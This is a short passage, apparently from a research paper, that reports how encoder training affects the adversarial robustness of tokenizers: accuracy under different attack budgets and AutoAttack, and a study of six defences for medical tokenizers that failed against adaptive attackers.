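The codebook stayed the same, so these gains come from the encoder. Rounding may still contribute once the encoder keeps its vectors close together, because vectors that differ only slightly then map to the same token.

The choice of attack again makes a large difference. At an attack budget of 2, the encoder trained with a budget of 4 kept 66.3% accuracy against the kind of attack used in its training, but only 31.9% against AutoAttack. Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences for medical tokenizers, including encoder training and noise before rounding, and none fixed every kind of failure. Several stopped working when the attacker took the defence into account.
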